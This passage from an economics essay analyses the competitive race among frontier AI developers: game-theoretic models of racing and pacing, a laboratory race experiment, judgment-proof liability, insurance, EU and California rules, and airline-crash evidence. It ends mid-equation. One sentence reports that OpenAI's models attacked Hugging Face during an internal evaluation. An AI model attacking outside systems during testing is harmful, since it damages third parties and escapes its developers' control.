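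The model has only two firms, and neither pays for safety research, because the threshold rises by itself. The firms can invest in safety only by delaying. They also ignore harm to everyone else, and pacing would be easier if they gave that harm any weight.

### Three labs with and without a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster companies would go when competing. In the model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. The race covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that reaches the end of this period early is more likely to win a commercial prize. With Gan's numbers, a one-year lead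 multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future earnings of all three.

Delay is useful because safety knowledge accumulates in the meantime. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly hazard added up over the whole takeoff. A racing lab accepts the month only if

V ≥ N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

Here N is the number of labs, r the monthly interest rate, κ the value of a month's lead in the contest, and π the prize's share of everything the industry stands to earn. The first term is N·r rather than r because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. With three labs, each counts one-third, so the danger has to be three times as great before a lab will wait. The second term reflects the contest, since a lab that waits gives its rivals a better chance at the prize.

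With r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, a lab will accept a month of delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points. Under a rule that set the same research share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff, no lab would fall behind the others, and a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
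|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

When Gan removes the contest, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the risk under the common rule. The contest's share is smaller if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research. That change lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The two causes reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores most of the danger will take bigger risks for the same prize.

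These numbers are fitted to a scenario and are not estimates of what real companies would do. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that his racing labs would put 50% of their computing power into research. He can therefore show how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this fast, but not that they would. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. Below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose 50%.

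If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the race would become less dangerous, so the labs would speed up, and the risk would fall only to 54%. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 lets each company choose its own speed, so Gan expects that it won't slow the race.

The labs in that example use the remaining 75% for research and none for customers. They can do this because customer revenue has no value in Gan's model. Real developers need that revenue to pay for their chips, so they would probably race less single-mindedly, although the money could also help them race for longer.

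### What people do in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people, recruited online, play the part of technology companies. They competed in pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points according to what both had chosen:

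| Player's choice | Opponent chose Safe | Opponent chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of ending it, for an average of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

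Two players who always chose Safe would get about 59 points each in a nine-round race. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the whole prize. Even in the riskiest group, this player would have only a 10% chance of a setback and could expect about 99 points.

Both of the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and people who took more risks in a separate test weren't more likely to choose it. The finding in the title comes from an analysis of 2,888 decisions that they did afterwards. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 limit). In another version, the increase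 was about a quarter and wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the effect disappeared or even reversed.

The evidence that falling behind has an effect is therefore weak, and the paper's title overstates it. The opponent's last move predicted behaviour much better. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the opponent had chosen it (p = 0.001 to 0.002). This is still only an association, because each move depended on everything that had happened before. The experiment also differs from the models in an important way, in that an accident harmed only the player who had chosen Unsafe.

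### Investors and the cost of waiting

The models represent impatience as an interest rate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher rate makes racing easier to sustain because it gives profits now more weight relative to a disaster later. In Gan's model, each lab's hurdle includes the rate multiplied by the number of labs. If investors wanted 12% a year instead of 3%, the hurdle would rise from 8.3% to 10.5%, a fairly small effect compared with that of the contest itself.

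Capital spending can add to the pressure, since a developer's bills continue while it delays a launch, as Globes pointed out. The bills are due whether or not it launches, so in theory only the lost income should affect its decision, but a developer that has borrowed heavily may run out of money while it waits. Its shareholders would lose their investment if it went bankrupt, and they can't lose more than that if the untested model causes an accident, so they may prefer to launch.

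A planned share offering makes an early launch especially valuable. Suppose a company worth $900 billion intends to sell 5% of itself in the autumn. If launching a leading model before the sale would raise its value to $1 trillion, it would bring in an extra $5 billion, which it would keep even if a rival overtook it by Christmas. Three more months of testing could cost it that money. An embarrassing accident just before the sale would also be expensive, so the company has a strong reason to prevent failures that investors would notice soon, but little financial reason to work on a danger that might appear in five years.

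Some investors should want a slower race. A fund with equal stakes in three developers gains nothing when one wins the prize instead of another, and it loses if any of them causes a catastrophe. Its position is like the one under Gan's common rule. But the executives and employees who decide when to launch mostly own shares in only one AI company.

Most of the evidence for this is indirect. Dario Amodei told investors that safety is good for Anthropic's business, which he probably wouldn't have done if he thought they saw it only as a cost. His statement doesn't show whether they would accept a delay that let OpenAI take a market.

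### How much being first is worth

All these arguments weaken if a company gains little by being first. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a head start cuts the research share from 50% to 8% and the risk from 75% to 49%. Removing the effect entirely lowers the risk to 12%, so the disputed size of the first-mover advantage affects his results more than almost anything else.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms may deploy AI too early if being first brings an advantage, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait to learn from its rivals' experiments at the rivals' expense, in which case fewer firms enter than would maximise their joint profit. A firm that waits for this reason isn't necessarily investing in safety, although fewer untested systems reach the public in the meantime.

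An early lead in chatbots seems to have been valuable but far from permanent. ChatGPT was the first chatbot to become famous, and more than three years after its launch it still had more daily users in America than any other leading chatbot app. But its share had been shrinking for months.

People who believe in a decisive advantage would reply that chatbots are the wrong comparison. If AI begins to do AI research, a lead of a few months could grow, because the leader's models would help build the next ones faster. In Gan's model, which includes this acceleration, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals level with each other still wins the prize only 55% of the time. That figure depends on the value he fitted for κ, so it can't settle whether a lead would be decisive. Developers may also race because they believe a lead would be decisive, whether or not they are right.

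### Whether one firm's restraint slows the others

Developers often say that slowing down alone would be pointless. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

This assumes something like a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player collective action problem in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that assumption. It argues that people may overestimate the gains from racing, and that a player who races makes its opponents more likely to race too, which creates part of the threat that was supposed to justify racing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, also disputes the assumption. His students often ask why anyone is still building something so dangerous, and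 the usual answer is that AI is an arms race.

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that the critics are at least partly right. When the hazard is low, both firms prefer racing to pacing, so their interests conflict with the public's but not with each other's. When the hazard is in the middle range, each firm wants to pace if the other will, so the obstacle is a lack of confidence in each other. The game resembles a prisoner's dilemma only when firms can hide their progress for too long, because each would then gain by secretly speeding up. In Gan's model, by contrast, a lab always gains by breaking a voluntary agreement to keep to the slow common pace. Companies that would pace if they trusted each other might be able to build that trust by opening their laboratories to inspectors, but companies in Gan's model would need an enforced rule.

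The models also disagree about how rivals respond when one firm commits itself to going slower:

| Model | How rivals respond to one firm's restraint |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | With two teams that don't know anyone's capability, the rival takes more precautions |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | They slow down, and every firm can end up better off |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The rival slows down in the pacing equilibrium, but not in the racing one |
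| Gan | They slow part of the way, or may even speed up, depending on the prize |

Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements between teams but don't analyse a commitment by just one of them. Their model can be applied to that case, using the two-team example with µ = 1 and e = 1. If one team promises complete safety and keeps its word, the other becomes more likely to win. The other team then has more to lose from its own recklessness, so its best level of safety rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The careful team wins less often, but its expected payoff still rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because its system always works when it does win.

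UChicago Harris describes a similar effect in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which occurs if the commitment is credible. A press release saying that safety comes first would presumably not be enough, since any firm can publish one.

Gan is more pessimistic. When one of the three labs in his model cuts its research share from 50% to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if the same limit applied to all three. That is still a large reduction in absolute terms, so it helps even when only one lab limits itself, but that lab gives up most of its chance at the prize.

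His rivals respond less because restraint has two opposite effects on them. Each has a better chance of winning, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is also what makes Armstrong's second team more careful. But with one lab out of the way, the contest between the other two is closer, and an extra month's lead does more for each of them. For a small amount of restraint, the first effect is stronger only if

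prize / value a lab keeps without winning > N·(N − 2)

With two labs, the right-hand side is zero, so a rival always slows down at least a little. With three labs, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than 3 times what a lab would keep anyway, and with five, more than 15 times. Otherwise they speed up. The models may therefore disagree partly because they assume different numbers of firms. A developer with one serious competitor has more reason to hope that restraint will spread than a developer with four.

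The laboratory race partly supports the hopeful view, since players were more likely to choose Safe after their opponent had done so. But those players had only one opponent and saw its choice at the end of every round. An AI company has several rivals, and they may not find out for months that it has slowed down.

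## Liability, insurance and regulation as substitutes for customer pressure

Courts, insurers and regulators can change a developer's decisions even when it has more customers than it can serve, because their influence does not depend on public trust. A firm at full capacity still spends on safety to reduce its own accident losses, and these institutions can make those losses larger. A court can order the firm to compensate outsiders for their losses. An insurer charges a yearly premium for taking on the risk, and a regulator can require a precaution or fine the firm for leaving it out.

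### Harm that exceeds what a company is worth

Suppose a developer worth $800 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $4 trillion in harm. Society's expected loss is $4 billion. Even if a court were certain to hold the developer responsible, its owners couldn't lose more than $800 billion, so their expected loss is only $0.8 billion. Society would gain from a measure that costs $1.5 billion and removes the risk, but a developer that cares only about profit would reject it unless the company were worth more than $1.5 trillion.

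A firm is "judgment-proof" if it can't pay the full damages it might owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how such a firm behaves. If it has assets y and might cause harm h, it chooses the level of care x that minimises

x + p(x)·min(y, h)

Here x is the cost of care and p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)·h instead. When y is smaller than h, the firm takes too little care, and if its assets are small enough, it takes none. It also takes on risky projects too readily. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

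The problem is less severe when courts use a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it was less careful than it should have been. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes. Suppose a $0.5 billion measure would halve the developer's risk. Under strict liability, adopting it saves the developer only $0.4 billion, so the developer refuses. Under negligence, adopting it frees the developer from all liability, which is worth $0.8 billion, so the developer accepts. But the court has to know what a careful developer would have done. The developer would also still reject the $1.5 billion measure under either rule.

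The $800 billion is also a market value, mostly expected future profits, so victims could collect only a fraction of it after a disaster. And if the disaster would ruin the company anyway, because customers left or the government shut it down, the owners would lose nothing more from a lawsuit. The threat of damages therefore works best for harm that would be expensive but that the company would survive.

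*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) illustrates how far the damage from a disaster could exceed a company's ability to pay. It cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. A company with $800 billion in assets could cover all of the hurricane damage but only 5% of the pandemic's cost.

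### A test in the Texas oil fields

Oil and gas drilling provides unusually direct evidence that judgment-proof firms take less care. Drillers are supposed to plug their wells when they run dry, but a small driller can go bankrupt and leave the job to the state. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring operators to obtain a bond, under which an insurer promises to pay if the operator doesn't. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set premiums based on a driller's safety record and ability to cover environmental costs.

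Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the rule's staggered start as a natural experiment. Each driller had to comply when it renewed its annual licence between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months and firms couldn't change them, so in any month Boomhower could compare drillers that already needed a bond with similar ones that didn't yet.

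Boomhower reports in an online appendix that becoming bonded cut the output of the smallest 80% of firms by about 5%. Renewing a licence in the years just before and after had no measurable effect. The share of firms leaving the industry rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of about 10%. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left that year, compared with 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, 7% left in both years.

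The environmental results were larger. The number of unplugged wells abandoned each month by firms leaving the industry fell from about 16 to about 3, and the number of abandoned wells per lease fell by 65%. Violations of water protection rules fell by a quarter, and blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69%. These figures compare Texas before and after the change, so something else could have contributed. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the fall in blowouts was 51%.

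Some of the improvement came from drillers becoming more careful, and some from the worst ones closing. Most of the closed firms' production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. An insurance requirement in AI might similarly drive out companies that no insurer will cover. Several models of the AI race suggest that fewer competitors would make the field safer, though customers might pay higher prices.

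Frontier developers are far bigger than Texan drillers, but in Shavell's theory a firm's incentive to take care depends on its size relative to the harm it could cause. By that measure, an $800 billion company facing $4 trillion in damages resembles a small driller. A more important difference is that insurers in Texas could look up a driller's past violations, while no AI company has a record of catastrophes for an insurer to examine.

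The Texan rule's later history is less encouraging. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* puts the cost of plugging and cleaning up the state's wells at up to $37.9 billion, while Texas holds only $565 million in bonds. Mother Jones' *Texas Is Lousy With Podunk Oil Wells, Creating Headaches for Landowners* (2026) reports a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells (unplugged wells whose operators have gone out of business). Another 159,000 wells are inactive, and some operators keep a well producing a trickle to delay the expense of closing it. A bond evidently gives a driller an incentive to behave well only up to roughly its amount.

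Companies can also get rid of a liability by selling it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, studied hundreds of thousands of transfers of wells between 1992 and 2023. Low-earning wells often go to low-earning firms. After a transfer, wells produce about as much as comparable wells but are less likely to be plugged. An AI developer could similarly license a risky model to a small company to run, or put it in a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell suggests extending liability to parent companies and others who can control the risky firm. He also mentions criminal penalties, since an executive may fear prison even when the company has nothing more to lose.

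### Proving who caused the harm

To win in court, victims have to show that the developer's conduct caused their injury, and often that it was careless too. The example so far assumes they would certainly succeed. If they have only a one-in-four chance, the developer's expected loss from the $4 trillion disaster falls from $0.8 billion to $0.2 billion.

Liability is particularly hard to establish when someone misuses an AI. If a terrorist builds a weapon with a chatbot's help, the developer can argue that the terrorist is to blame, or that the same instructions were available in a library. If an AI agent causes damage, the companies involved can blame one another. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but the victim still has to prove the other elements of the claim.

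Lawsuits can be expensive for developers when harm is easy to trace. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million works. Writers could identify their books in the pirate libraries the company had downloaded. Few victims of a cyberattack could so easily show which model the attacker had used, although developers' records of conversations might help if a court could obtain them.

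### Two ways to make damages larger

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts use punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, to charge developers for the risk of catastrophes too large for them to pay for. Courts would award these damages in smaller cases where the same carelessness could have caused far greater harm.

In the $4 trillion example, the developer cannot pay $3.2 trillion of the harm, which leaves an expected $3.2 billion uncovered. Suppose the same flaw also has a 2% chance of causing a minor accident with $100 million in damage. If the court adds $160 billion in punitive damages in that case, the developer expects to pay another $3.2 billion. Added to what it already expects to pay for the larger accident, this equals the $4 billion expected cost to society. The developer would then pay $1.5 billion for a measure that prevented both kinds of accident.

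This solution is elegant in theory, but the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. The punitive award in this example is also 1,600 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The method also fails if no smaller accident precedes the catastrophe, and it gives developers a strong reason to conceal minor accidents.

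Friedman would instead make the rest of the industry pay any damages that the company at fault can't. American states already require insurers to cover the policyholders of a competitor that fails, and nuclear operators share the cost of a very large accident. Each AI company's share would depend on how risky it was.

With five developers worth $800 billion each, the one responsible would lose everything, and the other four would have to cover the remaining $3.2 trillion, which would take all they had. Each of those four therefore bears an expected loss of $0.8 billion from a danger in the fifth's laboratory. If each of the four contributed $0.2 billion to the $1.5 billion measure, the fifth would pay only $0.7 billion. This is slightly less than its own expected loss, so it would agree.

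They might not reach this agreement, since each of the four would like the other three to pay. Friedman expects them to protect themselves through measures such as outside audits, shared safety tools or a mutual insurance fund, and he suggests exempting such agreements from antitrust law. His proposal could also slightly reduce the race between developers, because a company would no longer gain from a rival's recklessness.

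One objection is that a company might take less care if others will pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is that others would pay only after the company had exhausted its own money, so it would behave no worse than it does now, when the public bears the losses the company can't cover. However, he also considers rescuing a responsible company that was close to a safety breakthrough, which would weaken this answer considerably.

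Friedman's formula measures risk by computing power, model size and AI revenue, which are easy to observe but reflect a company's size more than its caution. A developer that ran twice as many safety tests wouldn't owe less, and it might owe more if the formula counted the extra computing power. The proposal also depends on courts first finding companies liable, as Friedman acknowledges.

### What insurance can and cannot price

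An insurer that understands a risk will charge a careful customer less, so the customer saves money immediately, not only if an accident happens. But judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy insurance. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might owe $100,000 in damages. About 70% of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses this person would never have had to bear.

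A legal requirement to buy liability insurance can strengthen the incentive to reduce risk for people who couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, describes someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, this person's expected loss is $1,000, because they can lose only the $100,000 they have. If the law requires $500,000 of coverage, the premium is $5,000. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point reduces the uninsured person's expected loss by $100. With the required insurance, it also lowers the premium by $500, if the insurer notices the improvement.

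Requiring a company to buy liability insurance can make it less careful if the insurer doesn't notice what precautions it takes. The premium stays the same whatever the company does, and the company has less to fear from an accident. In Shavell's example, a utility with $200 million in assets has to buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. It might skip extra inspections or better training because they wouldn't lower its premium, whereas without insurance it would be risking its own $200 million. Insurers find it much easier to check whether a safety device exists than how well people behave. At an AI company, they could confirm that a filter was running but would struggle to tell how seriously managers took a worrying test result.

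AI also makes it harder to spread risk. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because its chatbot fails. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely pay much more than $120 million. If all the businesses use the same model and one flaw would affect every chatbot, the average yearly loss is still $100 million, but the insurer now faces a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. It has to hold far more capital and may prefer not to sell the policy.

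Insurers have begun to act on this concern. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use them. Verisk, which writes standard contracts for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. By contrast, the start-up Armilla began offering policies in 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI system performs worse than expected.

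These new policies mainly cover the ordinary errors that business customers already worry about. Developers have much less coverage for a catastrophe. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks by October 2025, although one of the newspaper's sources gave a lower figure. That is less than a hundredth of 1% of the $4 trillion in the example. The developer stands to lose $800 billion of its own, so insurance would make the $1.5 billion measure worthwhile only if it covered about another $700 billion and the premium fell when the developer adopted the measure. No insurer covers a single customer for anything close to that amount. Insurance could therefore make developers more careful about moderate accidents, but preventing the worst disasters would require a government guarantee or direct regulation.

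### Why a bill for the damage may not be enough

Economists usually recommend making a company pay for the harm it does to others and then letting it decide how to act. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) argues that this won't work for AI because developers and the rest of society disagree about how dangerous it is.

Suppose a product is worth $100 to each user and sells for that price. The regulator expects each user to cause $150 of harm to other people, but the developer expects only $60. If the government bills the developer for the harm after it happens, the developer expects to keep $40 per user and releases the product. By the regulator's estimate, society loses $50 per user. The developer is acting in good faith, since it believes the bill will be small.

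Limited liability is a problem even when everybody agrees. Suppose the $150 is a 1-in-100 chance of $15,000 in harm per user, and the developer can't pay more than the $100 it earned. The developer then expects to pay only $1 of the $150.

The government could charge $150 per user in advance. That would stop the release, but it wouldn't solve a subtler problem with testing. In the model, a developer can first give the product to a limited number of people to learn how dangerous it is. Let N be the population and M the number of test users who would reveal the danger for certain. If n people take part, the chance of learning the truth is (n/M)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. The best number of test users, up to a maximum of M, is

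n = M·(α·Λ·N/M)^(1/(1−α))

Here Λ is the expected value of the information divided by the cost of exposing one more person. If N is 100 million, M is 10 million and α is one-half, a regulator that puts Λ at 0.10 would choose 2.5 million test users. An optimistic developer that puts it at 0.15 would choose 5.6 million, because it expects the test to go well and worries less about the people in it. The regulator could correct for this if it knew what the developer believed, but asking wouldn't help, because a developer could pay less by pretending to be worried.

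Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend requiring a regulator's approval to release a product, instead of imposing a financial charge. The regulator either approves the product at once or limits how many people can test it. After a limited test, it uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release or order a withdrawal. This works whatever the developer believes and however little money it has. Financial regulators already run limited trials of new products this way, and road safety authorities do the same with self-driving cars.

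The model assumes that the regulator judges the danger correctly on average and sees the same results as the developer. It also assumes that withdrawing the product ends the harm, which isn't true of an AI model that anyone can download and keep. Finally, it assumes that the danger begins at release, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before any regulator would have had to approve a launch. An approval system would need to cover what developers do inside their own laboratories, which is much harder to observe.

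If every developer has to pass the same test, a cautious developer also falls less far behind rivals that take more risks, as under Gan's common rule. Having to pay damages doesn't have this effect.

### Rules that are too weak

Weak regulation can be worse than none if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist, such as a medical software company, that adapts it for a particular use. The two share the revenue, and each can invest in both safety and performance.

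A minimum safety standard for specialists might backfire. For example, without regulation, the developer might provide 4 units of safety and the specialist might add 2, for a total of 6. The government then requires specialists to sell products with at least 5 units. Although the product already exceeds this standard, the developer can now cut its contribution to 1, knowing that the specialist must bring the total up to 5. The product ends up less safe than before, and the specialist pays for 4 of the 5 units.

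Laufer and colleagues find that a strong enough standard for both companies avoids this and can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Tsoy, by contrast, finds that a minimum standard for a developer's clients doesn't make the developer invest less. The two models describe the relationship between developers and clients differently, so whether a standard for clients backfires depends on details that are hard to check in practice. The results of both suggest that a standard for developers is the safer choice.

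### What the current rules make expensive

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion.

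The same company takes in about $4.2 billion a month. If obeying the rules meant giving up a full month's sales, it would lose less by breaking them and paying the fine. However, a company that delays a new model can usually keep selling the old one. Paying the fine is cheaper only if a month's delay would lose the company more than 36% of its usual sales for that month. If the company thinks it has only an even chance of being fined, that threshold drops to 18%. A developer that expects the new model to bring in many customers might therefore still be tempted to break the rules.

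The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which may be a more serious threat than a fine. A company that earned a quarter of its $50 billion annual revenue in Europe would lose about $1 billion each month it was out of that market, so its losses would exceed the maximum fine in six weeks.

California's rules are much cheaper to break. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in about ten minutes. The law may still help by making companies disclose information that buyers, insurers and courts can use. But since each company writes its own framework, it can avoid many violations by promising very little.

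The White House accord of September 2026 has no penalties at all.

| Rule | What a company risks by breaking it | What it can still do cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of yearly turnover, or losing access to the market | Break a rule when delay would cost more than the likely penalty |
| California's transparency law | Up to $1 million per violation | Promise little in its framework |
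| White House accord | Its reputation and the government's goodwill | Ignore the accord if neither matters much to its growth |

The accord relies on the kind of pressure that is weakest when public trust doesn't limit a company's growth. It could still have some effect if companies expect the government to replace it with a law when they misbehave.

### The costs of regulating

Opponents of regulation have good reasons to worry about innovation, because the same delay that prevents harm from a dangerous model deprives people of a useful one if the model is safe. If a medical model would save 1,000 lives a month, three months of testing would mean 3,000 deaths the model would have prevented, so the testing is worthwhile only if it can be expected to prevent more harm than that. Guerreiro and colleagues avoid part of this problem by letting the regulator approve a product immediately when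 its risks are small and well understood.

The regulator may not know which products those are. Friedman points out that developers have more expertise and money than their regulators, and a rule that covers only models above a certain size will miss smaller ones that later become just as dangerous. Guerreiro and colleagues think that global testing and approval would require large public investment in computing power and expertise. Without it, the regulator would have to rely on the companies' own account of their systems, and its approval might be little evidence that a product is safe.

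Rules can also protect large companies from competition. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.04% of turnover for a company with $50 billion but 20% for one with $100 million. The Texan bond requirement had a similar effect, as small drillers closed and large ones took over most of their production. That was probably good for Texas because the large drillers had better records, but nobody has shown that the largest AI companies are the most careful.

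Requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of money is especially crude. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars in damage but has an expected loss of only $100,000. Its owner might gladly pay $100,000 to operate, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets would keep the plant closed. California takes the opposite approach and applies its main duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This spares start-ups a burden they might not survive, but a start-up with a dangerous model and very little money also has the least to fear from a lawsuit.

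## Other industries: when customers punished unsafe firms

Lawsuits may do little to make products safer if buyers already punish companies for dangerous ones. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue roughly this in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), at least for widely sold goods such as cars, because buyers who hear about accidents go elsewhere and regulators set minimum standards. Polinsky and Shavell also estimate that for every dollar a victim receives through a lawsuit, about another dollar goes to legal and administrative costs.

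Law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that injured people deserve redress whether or not their lawsuits make products safer, and that limited evidence of deterrence doesn't show there is none. Polinsky and Shavell also rely on buyers and regulators together, so their argument leaves open how much buyers can do alone, a question on which several industries offer evidence.

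### Passengers after a plane crash

Airline customers ought to be well placed to punish unsafe firms. Crashes are widely reported, the victims are the passengers, and many routes have more than one airline. Economists usually measure the punishment with an event study, which compares an airline's share price after a crash with its normal movements. An unusual fall indicates how much future profit investors expect the airline to lose.

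*Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) separated crashes that were the airline's fault from those that weren't. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reviews the results. After 34 crashes involving pilot error between 1964 and 1987, the airline's shares fell by about 1.6% on the first day and 2.3% over two days, a loss of $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars. After 22 crashes for which the airline wasn't to blame, shares fell about half as much, though this estimate is very imprecise. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punish only airlines at fault. Rose objects that a statistical test can't rule out that both kinds of crash had the same effect.

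Higher insurance premiums explain a third to a half of the loss after a pilot-error crash. The rest might come from passengers who stay away. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) tested this by comparing each airline's traffic after a crash with the traffic expected without one. It found almost no lost demand before the government deregulated the industry in 1978. After 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, airlines lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, but the estimate is at best barely statistically significant.

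Borenstein and Zimmerman also found that, across 62 crashes with passengers on board, the airlines' shares fell by about 1.3% on the first trading day after the crash. They describe this loss as quite small relative to the total cost to society. Even the $31 million loss that Mitchell and Maloney found would be only $310,000 per death in a crash that killed 100 people.

The estimates of lost traffic and lost share value are hard to reconcile. Rose estimates from the lost traffic that airlines lost an average of more than $100 million in revenue per crash, several times the fall in their share value. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, give smaller figures for the same study, about $40 million in lost demand and $4.5 million in share value, but the gap remains. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, doubt that managers can learn much about safety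 from share prices. They attribute the price movements after accidents to short-term trading by investors.

Later crashes have had similar effects. Salon's *An American Airlines jet crashed but the company's stock didn't* (2025) cites a study of 138 accidents between 1962 and 2003, which found that an airline's shares typically fall by about 2.8% on the first full business day after a major crash. American's shares fell in line with this after its crash in January 2025. American later cut its forecast for quarterly revenue growth from 3–5% to almost nothing. Seattle Medium's *Delta Air Lines crash halts travel* reports that American's chief executive named the crash as a major reason, along with economic uncertainty.

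Passengers may care about safety even if they react weakly to a crash, because one crash may tell them little about the airline. Suppose nine airlines in ten are careful and have a 1% chance of a crash each year, while the tenth is careless and has a 2% chance. When an airline crashes, the chance that it is the careless one rises from 10% to about 18%. A well-informed passenger would raise their estimate of its yearly risk only from 1.10% to 1.18%, and might sensibly keep flying with it. Rose argues that small reactions could mean either that passengers don't notice differences in safety or that airlines fear for their reputations so much that they never become careless, and event studies can't distinguish between these explanations.

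Passengers would also need to know which airline is safer before they book. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, asks why airlines almost never compete on safety when theory predicts that they should. Two identical airlines can compete only on price, which eats up their profits, so one of them would do better to offer more safety at a higher fare. In his model, a passenger who is going to fly chooses the safer airline if

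θ > (p₁ − p₂)/(S₁ − S₂)

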